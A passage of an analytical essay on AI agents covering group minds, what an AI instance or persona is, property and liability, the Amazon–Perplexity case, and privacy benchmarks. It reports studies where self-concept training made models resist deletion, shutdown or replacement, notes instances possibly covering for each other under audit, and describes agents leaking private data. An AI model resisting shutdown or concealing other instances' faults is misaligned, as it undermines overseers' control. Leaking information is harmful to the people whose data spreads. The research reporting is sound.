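Each director's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for buying an oven and still votes against buying one. To avoid contradicting itself, the board must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. For example, it could vote only on the two reasons and then buy the oven, even though Ben and Carla oppose it. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its views consistent in this way has views of its own, because nobody can work them out by polling the members on each question separately.

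This doesn't require a group mind. The board's view exists because three people follow a procedure, which they can abandon. But researchers could test whether a swarm does more than count votes by giving its agents linked questions like these and checking whether the swarm detects and resolves the contradiction.

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin defines a self by how far its goals extend in space and time. He suggests that a bacterium's goals cover a tiny distance and a few minutes, while a person can work for a peace treaty she won't live to see. Cells that exchange signals can pursue larger goals together than they could alone, such as regrowing a salamander's leg to the right size. He describes cancer as cells reverting from these shared goals to small ones of their own.

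On Levin's account, linking people and AI systems would create a larger self only if they came to pursue a larger goal together. The network spans the world, but it is hard to name a goal that it pursues as a whole. The reach of an agent's goals also doesn't show where the agent's own parts end. A woman in Oslo can campaign against malaria in Malawi without any part of her being in Malawi.

### Whether an AI is its weights, an instance or a persona

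The agent is harder to identify when someone asks an AI model for help with a tax form. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates.

The weights are the same in every conversation, but a model may argue for a tenant in one conversation and for her landlord in another. If the weights were the agent, that agent would have contradictory goals. The hardware is an even worse candidate for the agent, because successive replies in one conversation can come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once.

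An instance has one record and usually one set of instructions, so it is a more coherent agent, as the fight between Anthropic's instances suggests. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation thread. Companies sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, and on his view the user is still talking to the same thing afterwards.

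Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch replaces one mind with another. When a user asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line. If the company switched models after the words "His hunger", the new model would receive those words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit" instead.

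The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists even without a switch. He argues that the successive steps of a conversation share only a transcript and similar weights, too little to connect them into one mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also draws on its internal states from earlier steps. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

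That is a lot of information, but Beckmann and Butlin also explain that a new server can rebuild almost exactly the same internal states from the transcript and the weights. Birch could answer that the transcript and weights therefore already determine everything the links contain. The disagreement is about whether a mind needs a continuous process or only the means to reconstruct one.

The last candidate is the persona, a stable character with its own values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. A long conversation can gradually draw a model into a different persona that claims to be conscious. In one such conversation, Beckmann and Butlin weakened the stored traces of the new persona without changing the text. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time before the edit and a "language model"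 every time after it.

If each persona is a separate mind, a conversation in which the persona changes once contains two minds in succession. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people think he was still the same man, partly because he kept his memories. A new persona similarly has access to everything earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider this a real problem for the persona view, but they don't reject the view.

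The number of subjects in a swarm depends on what counts as a subject. If each instance is one, a swarm of ten thousand instances contains ten thousand subjects. But on what Beckmann and Butlin call the model-persona view, all the instances of a model that share a persona are manifestations of the same mind, so the swarm might contain only one subject.

A recognisable character is not enough to establish how many subjects there are. Loi (2026) points out in *This Is So Claude!* that people can recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing what produced it, and that another model or a human parodist may have written it. A listener may likewise recognise David Gilmour's style in a guitar solo played by somebody else. For questions about goals, the instance still seems the best candidate for the subject.

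### How a model's idea of itself changes its choices

Models can also have their own accounts of what they are. Loi describes work by Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2026), who distinguish six coherent ways for an AI to understand itself: as its weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, or a larger system that includes its surroundings. They tested whether models could adopt these views and whether doing so affected the models' behaviour. Loi adds that a boundary isn't the true one just because a model accepts it.

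The boundary a model accepts can still strongly affect its behavior. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models to identify with their weights, their running instance, their model family, their goal or their preferences. For each identity, they used 1,200 short dialogues that explained what "I" referred to and when it would end, but expressed no wishes about that ending. Models that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete them. Models that identified with an instance became 52 points more likely to reject its termination. They did not become more resistant to change in general, and often accepted other changes more readily than before.

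Hao and Ho then described a plan to shut the model down and give its work to a substitute that was either identical or unrelated to it.

| The model identifies with | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
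| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Its instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with something copyable were fairly willing to be shut down if a copy survived, and were more willing than untrained models to make copies. When an extra copy of themselves would bring no practical benefit, untrained models approved it 15 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 53 per cent for models that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences.

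These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so the results don't show that a model would copy itself if it could. They do suggest that developers can change what a model protects, perhaps without meaning to. An auditor who uses one instance to check another might prefer instances that think of themselves as separate, because they might be less inclined to cover for each other. Hao and Ho didn't test that, but in their experiment such instances gave the answers least accepting of shutdown.

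### Whether a country could be conscious

An agent can have goals without feeling anything, so group agency leaves open whether a group could be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes up that question in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists think that consciousness depends entirely on matter and how it is organised. His argument runs roughly as follows:

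1. Materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require human intelligence.
2. They should also accept that intelligent aliens could be conscious, even if their bodies were very unlike ours. He imagines one species whose brain is spread across detachable limbs that signal to each other with light, and another with colonies of ants in place of neurons.
3. The United States has the features that make these aliens plausible candidates. Its parts exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself and responds to threats and opportunities.
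4. Materialists therefore have little reason to deny that the United States is conscious too.

Schwitzgebel claims only that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true. Readers who find the idea of a conscious United States absurd may prefer to reject materialism or look for a mistake in the argument.

The third step is the most doubtful. The imagined ants are individually stupid, so something about the whole colony has to explain why the alien can hold a conversation. When the United States replies sensibly to a letter from France, the reply is sensible because intelligent diplomats wrote it. We have less reason to posit a further mind when the parts already have the abilities we are trying to explain. This weakens Schwitzgebel's comparison but doesn't refute him, because a country may also do things that no official understands. The same doubt applies to a global brain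 made of people.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different answer. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together affect one another in ways they would not if the system were divided. Under its exclusion rule, when systems overlap or one contains another, only the most integrated of them is conscious. The cells in a person's brain are much more integrated than the citizens of a country, so by this rule the person is conscious and the country is not.

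Suppose people and computers became so closely linked that the network was more integrated than any one brain. Under the exclusion rule, the network would become conscious and everyone in it would stop being conscious, although they might go on behaving as before. A theory that allowed minds within minds would avoid this strange result, but it would also lose the easy answer to Schwitzgebel.

### Merging and overlapping minds

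*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes how two human minds might become one. Each person would first receive an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer (the cortex). Over months or years, the brain would learn to use it as it uses its own tissue. Engineers could then connect the two extensions. If an economist and a physicist merged this way, the resulting mind might notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about.

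The proposal assumes that the cortex handles all kinds of information in much the same way, that scientists understand this process fairly well, and that the cortex can move information between its areas. Some evidence supports the first assumption. When experimenters rerouted signals from a young animal's eyes to the area that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. The second assumption is much more optimistic, and Sotala and Valpola admit that they skip many practical details.

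Sotala and Valpola's main evidence that a link could unite two minds comes from patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the nerve fibres, about 200 to 250 million of them, that connect the two halves of the brain. They cite the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work on such patients, in which each half seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention. They reason that if cutting the connection turns one mind into two, making a similar connection might join two minds.

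The evidence for two minds is less clear than this suggests. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two such patients could say where an object had appeared, or point to it with either hand, whichever half of the brain had received the image. But the patients couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. Their perception was divided, while their control of speech and action seemed largely unified. Joining two people's brains would also be much harder than rejoining two halves that had grown up together. The brain implant that Sotala and Valpola mention had 96 electrodes, while about 200 million fibres connect the halves of a brain.

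They expect a direct connection to produce a mind with a single focus of attention. With exocortices, there might be several streams of conscious thought drawing on a shared memory. If Albert and Bob merged, the result might remember both childhoods and feel that it had been both men. Some theories of identity imply that both men have survived, while others imply that neither has. The merger could fail if their values turned out to differ. For example, two people who joined because both wanted communism might discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

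Minds might also overlap without merging. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk on joint work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, Sebo distinguishes networked minds from combined minds. Networked minds pass thoughts or experiences to each other directly, without expressing them in words or actions. Combined minds have some of the very same mental states, so that one experience belongs to both.

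The closest human example is the Hogan twins, who were born with a bridge of tissue between their brains. According to Sebo, they report that they can see through each other's eyes and think each other's thoughts, yet they still appear to be separate people. If they really share an experience, that would count against the exclusion rule, which doesn't allow two conscious minds to overlap. But fast signals between two separate minds could produce much the same reports, so the twins may be networked without being combined.

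The difference matters when we ask how much good or harm the world contains. If two minds share one pleasure, Sebo would probably count it once, although both benefit from it. A million linked AI systems might therefore contain much less happiness or suffering than a million separate ones, if they could feel anything. Sebo also thinks that closely connected minds still have duties to each other as long as they keep separate beliefs and values. On his view, even someone who wants to stay sober by day and drink by night should look for a compromise between the two.

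### Whether an AI assistant is part of its user's mind

People already rely on outside devices without merging with anyone. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that part of a person's mind can lie outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address there, as other people would recall it from memory. He always carries the notebook and trusts it without question, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind.

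Schneider discusses the reply by Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa that notebooks and laptops aren't integrated closely enough with the brain. Most people who leave a laptop at home can still think. This objection is harder to apply to implants. In an example of Clark's, a woman called Diva loses the ability to divide after brain damage, and a chip in her brain restores it. It is hard to deny that the chip is part of how she thinks. An identical chip that sat on her desk and communicated with her brain by radio should count too, because a metre's difference in location shouldn't matter.

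An AI assistant is partly like Otto's notebook and partly like a secretary. Suppose a man relies so completely on an assistant to keep track of his appointments that he no longer knows what he is doing tomorrow. Its calendar could fairly be counted as part of his memory. But the assistant wouldn't be part of his conscious mind, because he doesn't experience what happens inside it, just as Otto doesn't experience the inside of a closed notebook.

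It also wouldn't make the assistant part of him as an agent. Unlike a notebook, an assistant may have instructions from the company that runs it, and because of what Schneider calls the network identification problem, he may not know which other systems it is connected to. If he asks for a quiet hotel and it chooses a noisy one that has paid to be recommended, another party's goals have influenced the choice. It isn't a bad decision made by part of his own mind, and he would be right to complain to the company.

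## Property: who owns and controls the parts

The man who asked for a quiet hotel directs his assistant, but he owns very little of what it depends on. One company owns the model's weights, another may own the servers, and the hotel owns its rooms.

The owner of a thing can normally use it, sell it and keep others from using it, and is often liable for harm it causes. These rights and duties can belong to different people. A tenant can live in a flat and lock the landlord out, but can't sell it. A company that rents a server can run agents on it but can't sell the server. If those agents send a shop a thousand false orders, the shop will need to know who is liable for its losses.

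Property boundaries often differ from the boundaries between subjects. Instances of one model can work for thousands of rival owners, and one company can own systems that pursue quite different goals.

### Coordinating without pooling knowledge

Separate owners can work together without merging or telling each other everything they know. The economist Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the people who know the local circumstances.

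That person still needs to know how badly others want the same resources. Prices supply this information, as in Heylighen's copper market. Hayek uses tin as his example and adds that a shortage also affects the metal's substitutes and everything made from it.

Prices work this way only if goods have owners who can refuse to sell. If anyone could take tin from a warehouse for free, tin would have no price to show that it was scarce.

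AI weakens part of Hayek's argument. His central planner had to rely on statistics, but an AI system could read the shipper's own account of the half-empty steamer and a million others like it. Getting honest accounts would be harder. If a planner hands out fuel according to need, the shipper gains by exaggerating his need, but if he has to buy the fuel, exaggerating costs him money. Prices reveal much less about harm to outsiders, such as the smoke from a tin smelter, unless someone can charge for it.

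### Computation as a market

In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed organising computing in the same way. Their paper *Markets and Computation* describes "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs buy processor time and memory from machine owners and charge each other for services. The person who uses the final result pays for everything that went into it.

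They thought programmers had already reinvented property. Early programs could change any data in the machine, so one part often corrupted data that another was using. Programmers responded with encapsulation, which stops one piece of software from reading or altering the inside of another. Each piece can then rely on its own data, much as a farmer can plant a field without worrying that a neighbour will plough it up.

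Processor time remained common property, however. Many systems gave every running process an equal turn. If two programs run one process each, each gets half the processor time, but if one starts eight more, it gets nine tenths. Under the proposal, that program would have to pay for the extra time, so it would start more processes only if they were worth the cost.

Programs would also use prices to decide what to keep in memory. If a result costs 2 cents to recompute and other programs request it five times an hour, it is worth storing if storage costs less than 10 cents an hour. When memory becomes scarce, its price rises and programs discard their least valuable results, without any central program needing to track what the results are for.

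The main drawback is the computing needed to keep accounts. For a small enough calculation, recording the payment would take more computing than the calculation itself. *Markets and Computation* therefore expects computing to consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", as the human economy does.

### When a task belongs inside a firm

In human economies, those islands are mostly firms. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. His answer, which *Markets and Computation* adopts, is that buying has costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms, check the work and decide whom to trust. A task stays inside a firm as long as organising it there costs less than buying it.

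Suppose a furniture maker has 20 daily tasks, such as bookkeeping and deliveries, and the work itself costs the same whoever does it. Outsourcing a task adds $65 for finding and checking a supplier. Managing tasks inside the firm gets harder as their number grows, so the first adds $10, the second $20 and the nth $10n. The firm will keep six tasks, because managing the sixth adds $60, which is less than the $65 for outsourcing it, while managing a seventh would add $70.

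AI agents then take over the search for suppliers and the haggling. This cuts the cost of buying to $25, so the firm keeps only two tasks in-house. Later, agents learn to schedule and supervise the firm's own work, and the cost of managing the nth task falls to $2n. The firm grows to twelve tasks, twice its original size.

| | Cost of buying a task | Cost of managing the nth task | Tasks kept inside | Total cost of coordination |
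|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $65 | $10n | 6 | $1,120 |
| Agents help with buying | $25 | $10n | 2 | $480 |
| Agents also help with managing | $25 | $2n | 12 | $356 |

If *T* is the cost of buying a task and *mn* is the cost of managing the nth one, the firm keeps tasks up to about

n = T / m

In this example, agents cut *T* by 62 per cent and *m* by 80 per cent, so the firm ended up larger. If both had fallen by the same percentage, its size wouldn't have changed. So we can't predict from cheaper coordination alone whether a network will split among small owners or gather under a few large ones.

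Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, apply Coase's theory to AI agents. They point out that agents may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them very cheaply, and they expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. They don't predict whether firms will get bigger or smaller. If Genewein and colleagues are right that an AI chief executive could talk to nearly everyone in a huge organisation, the cost of managing may also fall a long way.

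Cheap agents can also create new problems. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. It makes sense for each applicant to have an agent write a hundred tailored letters, but employers then have to read them all and may find it harder to pick the right person.

For now, agents are also unreliable buyers. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* describes a test by the payment company Visa in which 22 AI models failed about 43 per cent of their shopping tasks. In more than half of the failures, the agent bought something that didn't meet the user's requirements. Customers save little effort if they have to check every order. According to Bain & Company, agents account for only 0.4 per cent of the world's online purchases, so most of the effects Coase's theory predicts would still be to come.

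### How open an agent market should be

If agents begin to trade with each other on a large scale, mistakes could spread faster than people can react. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade. They classify these economies by whether somebody designed them or they grew without a plan, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. They think the world is heading for an unplanned, highly permeable agent economy.

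Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a permeable agent economy, people's savings could be hit by a crash like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. But a sealed market would be useless, since an agent in it couldn't book its user a holiday. They suggest that risky sectors might test agents in a sealed market first, while other sectors do without one.

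Another option is to give agents a currency of their own. Suppose a fault leads agents to bid up the price of computing time tenfold in a minute. If their currency converts instantly into dollars, a firm could lose its cash before anyone notices. A daily limit on conversion would cap the loss, but it would also delay some legitimate trades.

No single party controls how permeable the whole economy is. A bank can keep its own agents in a closed market, but if other banks don't do the same, its customers will still suffer in a crash. Each firm also gains from connecting its agents to as many trading partners as possible, so being the first to hold back is expensive.

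Equal access would not make such a market fair, because more capable agents get better deals for their users. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remedy of giving every user the same number of credits and auctioning the shared resources. Say Nadia pays 60 of her 100 credits for a week in a beach flat, and Omar pays 20 for a week in a city flat. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither would swap their flat and remaining credits for the other's. Equal credits help only if rich users can't buy more of them. Even then, Tomašev and colleagues concede, a better agent may bid more cleverly, and people without agents are left out.

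### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Agents already cross property boundaries in ways the law did not anticipate. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to a court description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

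The user owns the computer and has the right to shop with her account, but Amazon owns the store. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when its Comet assistant was shopping on a person's behalf (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. She found strong evidence that it had entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

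On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law. The judges held that the user does, through her own computer, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court refused another request from Amazon to restore the ban.

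The ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and it allows Amazon to regulate access through its contracts with customers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon took this approach in September, when it blocked Meta's assistant Muse with a message that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity.

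That lawsuit is ongoing. On 1 December 2026 a judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). For now, sending an agent into a shop with the customer's permission probably isn't hacking in the Ninth Circuit's territory, at least if the agent works as Comet did in the August case. No court has issued a final ruling on whether the shop may turn the agent away.

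Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity's Comet posed as Google Chrome to hide what it was doing (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). A shop that can't tell agents from people will struggle to limit agents that overload its site or buy the wrong things.

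In The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity says that users should be free to choose their own AI and that Amazon wants to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Perplexity has a point, since a customer may ignore the advertisements or ask a friend to look through the results for her.

Requiring agents to identify themselves seems easier to defend than banning them, because it protects the shop without limiting the customer's choice. But shops can more easily block an agent that identifies itself, so companies have a reason to disguise their agents unless shops let identified ones in. A workable rule would probably have to cover both disclosure and access.

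The law professor Eric Goldman raises a problem for customers in his comments on McCarthy's article. If the user is the one who enters the site, Amazon may be able to sue her. And if every website can set binding rules about agents, people may break some without knowing.

### Shared protocols and closed systems

Agents with different owners need a common way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues name two standards: the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass work to each other. In Coase's terms, such protocols make buying cheaper, because a firm doesn't have to build a new connection for every supplier.

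Even when systems share a protocol, their owners decide who may connect, just as a householder decides who may plug a lamp into a standard socket. Amazon could adopt every shared protocol and keep blocking Muse.

Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, distinguish two kinds of agent by who controls them. A "bring-your-own" agent carries its user's instructions and preferences from site to site. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform, as hired shoes belong to the bowling alley. Someone looking for a tent could send her own agent to five shops, or ask one shop's agent, which has much better information about that shop's stock but may never show her a rival's lower price.

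Platforms have good reasons to prefer their own agents. A platform that runs the agent learns more about its customers, and can steer them towards profitable products and make it harder for them to leave. Platforms also pay to run their sites and keep the data accurate, while outside agents can use that data without contributing. Amazon restricts outside agents, and Realtid lists eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's among the other companies that limit or block them. As more sites do so, a user's own agent can search less of the market, and the platforms' agents become more attractive by comparison.

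Payment could relieve some of this pressure. Shahidi and colleagues describe a service from Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, which lets site owners charge agents for reading their pages. This is close to what Miller and Drexler wanted. Payment addresses the complaint about costs, but not the wish to keep customers away from rivals, and a platform could set a price high enough to amount to a ban. Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to require systems to work together and to prevent companies from unfairly excluding competitors, but warn that too much regulation could slow useful inventions.

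If closed systems become dominant, they may resemble the megasystems Schneider describes, with search, shopping and payment under one owner. Such a system would have fewer property boundaries inside it, and its owner could redirect all the parts at once. An open network may exchange just as much information, but many owners must agree to any change to the whole.

### Whether an AI agent could own property or pay damages

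In all these cases the agent acts for a person or company. Realtid reports that the electronics chain Best Buy treats an agent's purchase as the customer's own, while American Express and Stripe offer some protection when an agent buys the wrong thing. If an agent orders 40 lamps instead of four, the dispute is over which person or company should bear the loss.

One view is that whoever was careless should pay, such as a customer who approved the order without reading it. Another is strict liability, under which the company that made or supplied the agent pays even if it took all reasonable care. Strict liability gives the company a strong reason to prevent errors, but may discourage it from offering useful agents. Shahidi and colleagues note that the European Union's product liability directive of 2024 now covers software and its later updates, which matters because an agent may change after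 its user buys it.

An alternative is to let an AI agent own property and owe debts itself. Companies already do both without being conscious, so a lack of consciousness needn't disqualify an agent. An agent with its own funds could pay suppliers and sign contracts without approval. It could also compensate victims when dozens of firms had contributed to its work and nobody could tell which was at fault.

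But making an agent liable for the damage it causes could protect the people behind it. Suppose a company gives a trading agent $1,000, and the agent causes $50,000 of damage. If only the agent is liable, its victims lose $49,000 while the company keeps its earlier profits. The law could require the agent to carry insurance, but it could just as well require the company to insure itself, without creating a new kind of owner. Separate liability therefore makes the most sense when no responsible company can be found, which is also when an insurance requirement would be hardest to enforce.

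Fines might not influence an agent either. Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents get no satisfaction from being paid, and losing money may matter as little to them. An agent trained to protect its budget might respond to a fine, but it would also have a motive to hoard or hide money. Miller and Drexler's programs avoid this problem because their accounts mainly guide how resources are used, and people still own the machines. A company can get most of the same benefit by giving its agent a spending limit and remaining liable for what the agent buys.

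It is also hard to identify the owner. If an agent's bank account belongs to one instance, it is unclear who inherits the money when the conversation ends. If the account belongs to the model's weights, every instance could claim it, including two that are negotiating against each other. A company has registered directors and shareholders who can settle such questions, and lawmakers would have to create something similar before an AI agent could own anything.

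## Privacy: who may know what

Few people think that owning the computer that stores a patient's X-ray entitles a hospital to sell the X-ray to an advertiser. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) explains such judgements with the theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, a flow of personal information respects privacy if it fits the legitimate norms of its setting, such as medicine or education, and violates privacy if it breaks them.

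Five parameters describe a flow. In the knee operation, the hospital sends the patient's X-ray to her insurer:

| Parameter | Proper flow | A change that could make it improper |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | Her mother, whose illness the file mentions |
| Sender | The hospital | A cleaner who saw the X-ray on a screen |
| Recipient | Her insurer | Her employer |
| Type of information | The X-ray of her knee | Her psychiatrist's notes |
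| Terms of transmission | In confidence, to approve the payment | For sale |

Changing one entry can be enough, even if the other four stay the same.

Nissenbaum thinks the patient gives up no privacy in exchange for treatment when the hospital shares information appropriately. Many people instead think of privacy as secrecy, which would mean the patient loses some whenever the hospital sends anything to anyone. Her theory also treats consent as only one of many possible terms of transmission, while another common view equates privacy with control and accepts any flow the subject agreed to. But a patient who clicks "accept" on forty pages of terms hasn't made much of a choice, and a doctor may have to report an infectious disease whether or not the patient agrees.

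Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, but because norms can be bad, she also asks whether a new practice would better serve the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine, because patients who fear that their records will spread may lie to their doctors or stay away. The theory gives less guidance where no norm has had time to form, such as when insurers' AI agents question patients' agents.

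### What agents disclose

People keep the parts of their lives separate partly by telling different things to different people. An AI assistant with access to a woman's email, calendar and bank account may have information she gave separately to her doctor, her manager and her sister. If her manager asks the assistant why she can't meet on Thursday, it could reveal, in trying to help, that she has an appointment with a psychiatrist.

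Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested how often this happens. In one task, an agent had to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate, using emails and documents that also contained a background check the manager shouldn't receive. They ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 such tasks, five times each. Four of the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
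|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These figures don't show how often agents leak in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to make leaks more likely and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The differences between agents are more informative. All 12 agents completed over 90 per cent of the tasks, so doing the tasks well didn't prevent leaks, and the same model leaked more when run in one program than in another.

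The agents disclosed credit card details in 17 per cent of cases on average, but personal preferences in 85 per cent. They seem to protect facts that look sensitive in any setting and overlook those that are sensitive only if a particular person learns them.

Language models can also give private information to the wrong person. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), language models played two people in conversation, one of whom wanted the other's private details. In one scenario, a billing office needed a student's bank details to pay her a refund, but a fellow student asked for them. The models playing her sometimes gave them to him. In the main set-up, the models never disclosed private details when the task didn't require them and the person asking had no relevant role. They disclosed more when the task required the details but the wrong person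 asked than when someone with a relevant job elsewhere asked without needing them. A real need apparently made the models more likely to overlook who was asking.

An agent that refused every request would leak no private information but would be useless. In Goel and Gurevych's *Capable but Careless* (2026), GPT-5.4 leaked in only 19 per cent of scenarios, partly because it refused 42 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14 per cent and refused fewer than 2 per cent, so an agent can be discreet and still helpful.

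Agents may also be more likely to disclose private information when other agents do. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) put 2,533 agents on a simulated forum modelled on Moltbook for 25 simulated days, and gave each one a private profile of an invented human. A reply disclosed something private 12.8 per cent of the time if the previous reply had done so, and 1.6 per cent of the time otherwise. The researchers call this contagion, but the topic may explain part of it. Over 16 per cent of posts in the introductions subforum leaked private information, compared with under 2 per cent in some technical subforums, so leaks would cluster in the same threads even if no agent copied another.

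### Messages between agents

A user normally sees only the final answer. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation that disclosed no private information. They ran 1,000 scenarios on five models, with one agent delegating work to another, and recorded how often private information appeared where the task didn't require it.

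| | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 27.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |

In 41.7 per cent of runs, the agents leaked something before giving a final answer that leaked nothing. In a smaller set of scenarios chosen to test defences, however, final answers leaked more often (48 per cent) than messages and shared memory (31 per cent). The models tested are also old by now. By Nissenbaum's theory, a message between two agents in one company's system can be a leak, just as it would be if a hospital's billing clerk read the psychiatrist's notes, though some readers may not count it as one.

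Each agent added to a group is another possible recipient of private information. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with groups of two to ten agents. The share of scenarios with any improper disclosure stayed between 61 and 63 per cent as the groups grew. But in a hierarchy of seven agents, private information reached at least one of the added agents in about half the scenarios. The agents passed it on during ordinary work, without any attacker.

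Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter that hides or shares a private detail depending on who would receive it. Without a filter, 96.7 per cent of improper disclosures in their test got through. Hiding every private detail the software could detect cut this to 28.3 per cent, but let through only 20.5 per cent of proper disclosures. The filter that checked recipients let through 29.3 per cent of improper disclosures and 94.1 per cent of proper ones. This is good practical support for contextual integrity, because checking the recipient removed most of the apparent conflict between privacy and usefulness. Most of the remaining leaks happened because the software didn't recognise the information as private.

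### Harmless facts that reveal a secret

A filter that judges one message at a time can miss what several messages reveal together. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him was a murderer. Later a guest greets him and says he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks learns that the guest is a murderer, which neither remark reveals alone.

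*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) recreates this problem with agents. One agent might know which customer number belongs to John, another that this customer bought a blood pressure monitor, and a third that John has no diagnosed heart condition. Someone who questions all three can infer that John is worried about his heart. Across 119 scenarios, the questioner worked out the sensitive fact in over 60 per cent of attempts. This rate is close to a worst case, because the researchers had told the questioner which facts to collect and in what order.

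When the agents pooled their records of what the questioner had asked, and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86 to 90 per cent of the sensitive questions while still letting about two thirds of the harmless ones succeed. The drawback is that agents have to share more information with each other to limit what outsiders learn.

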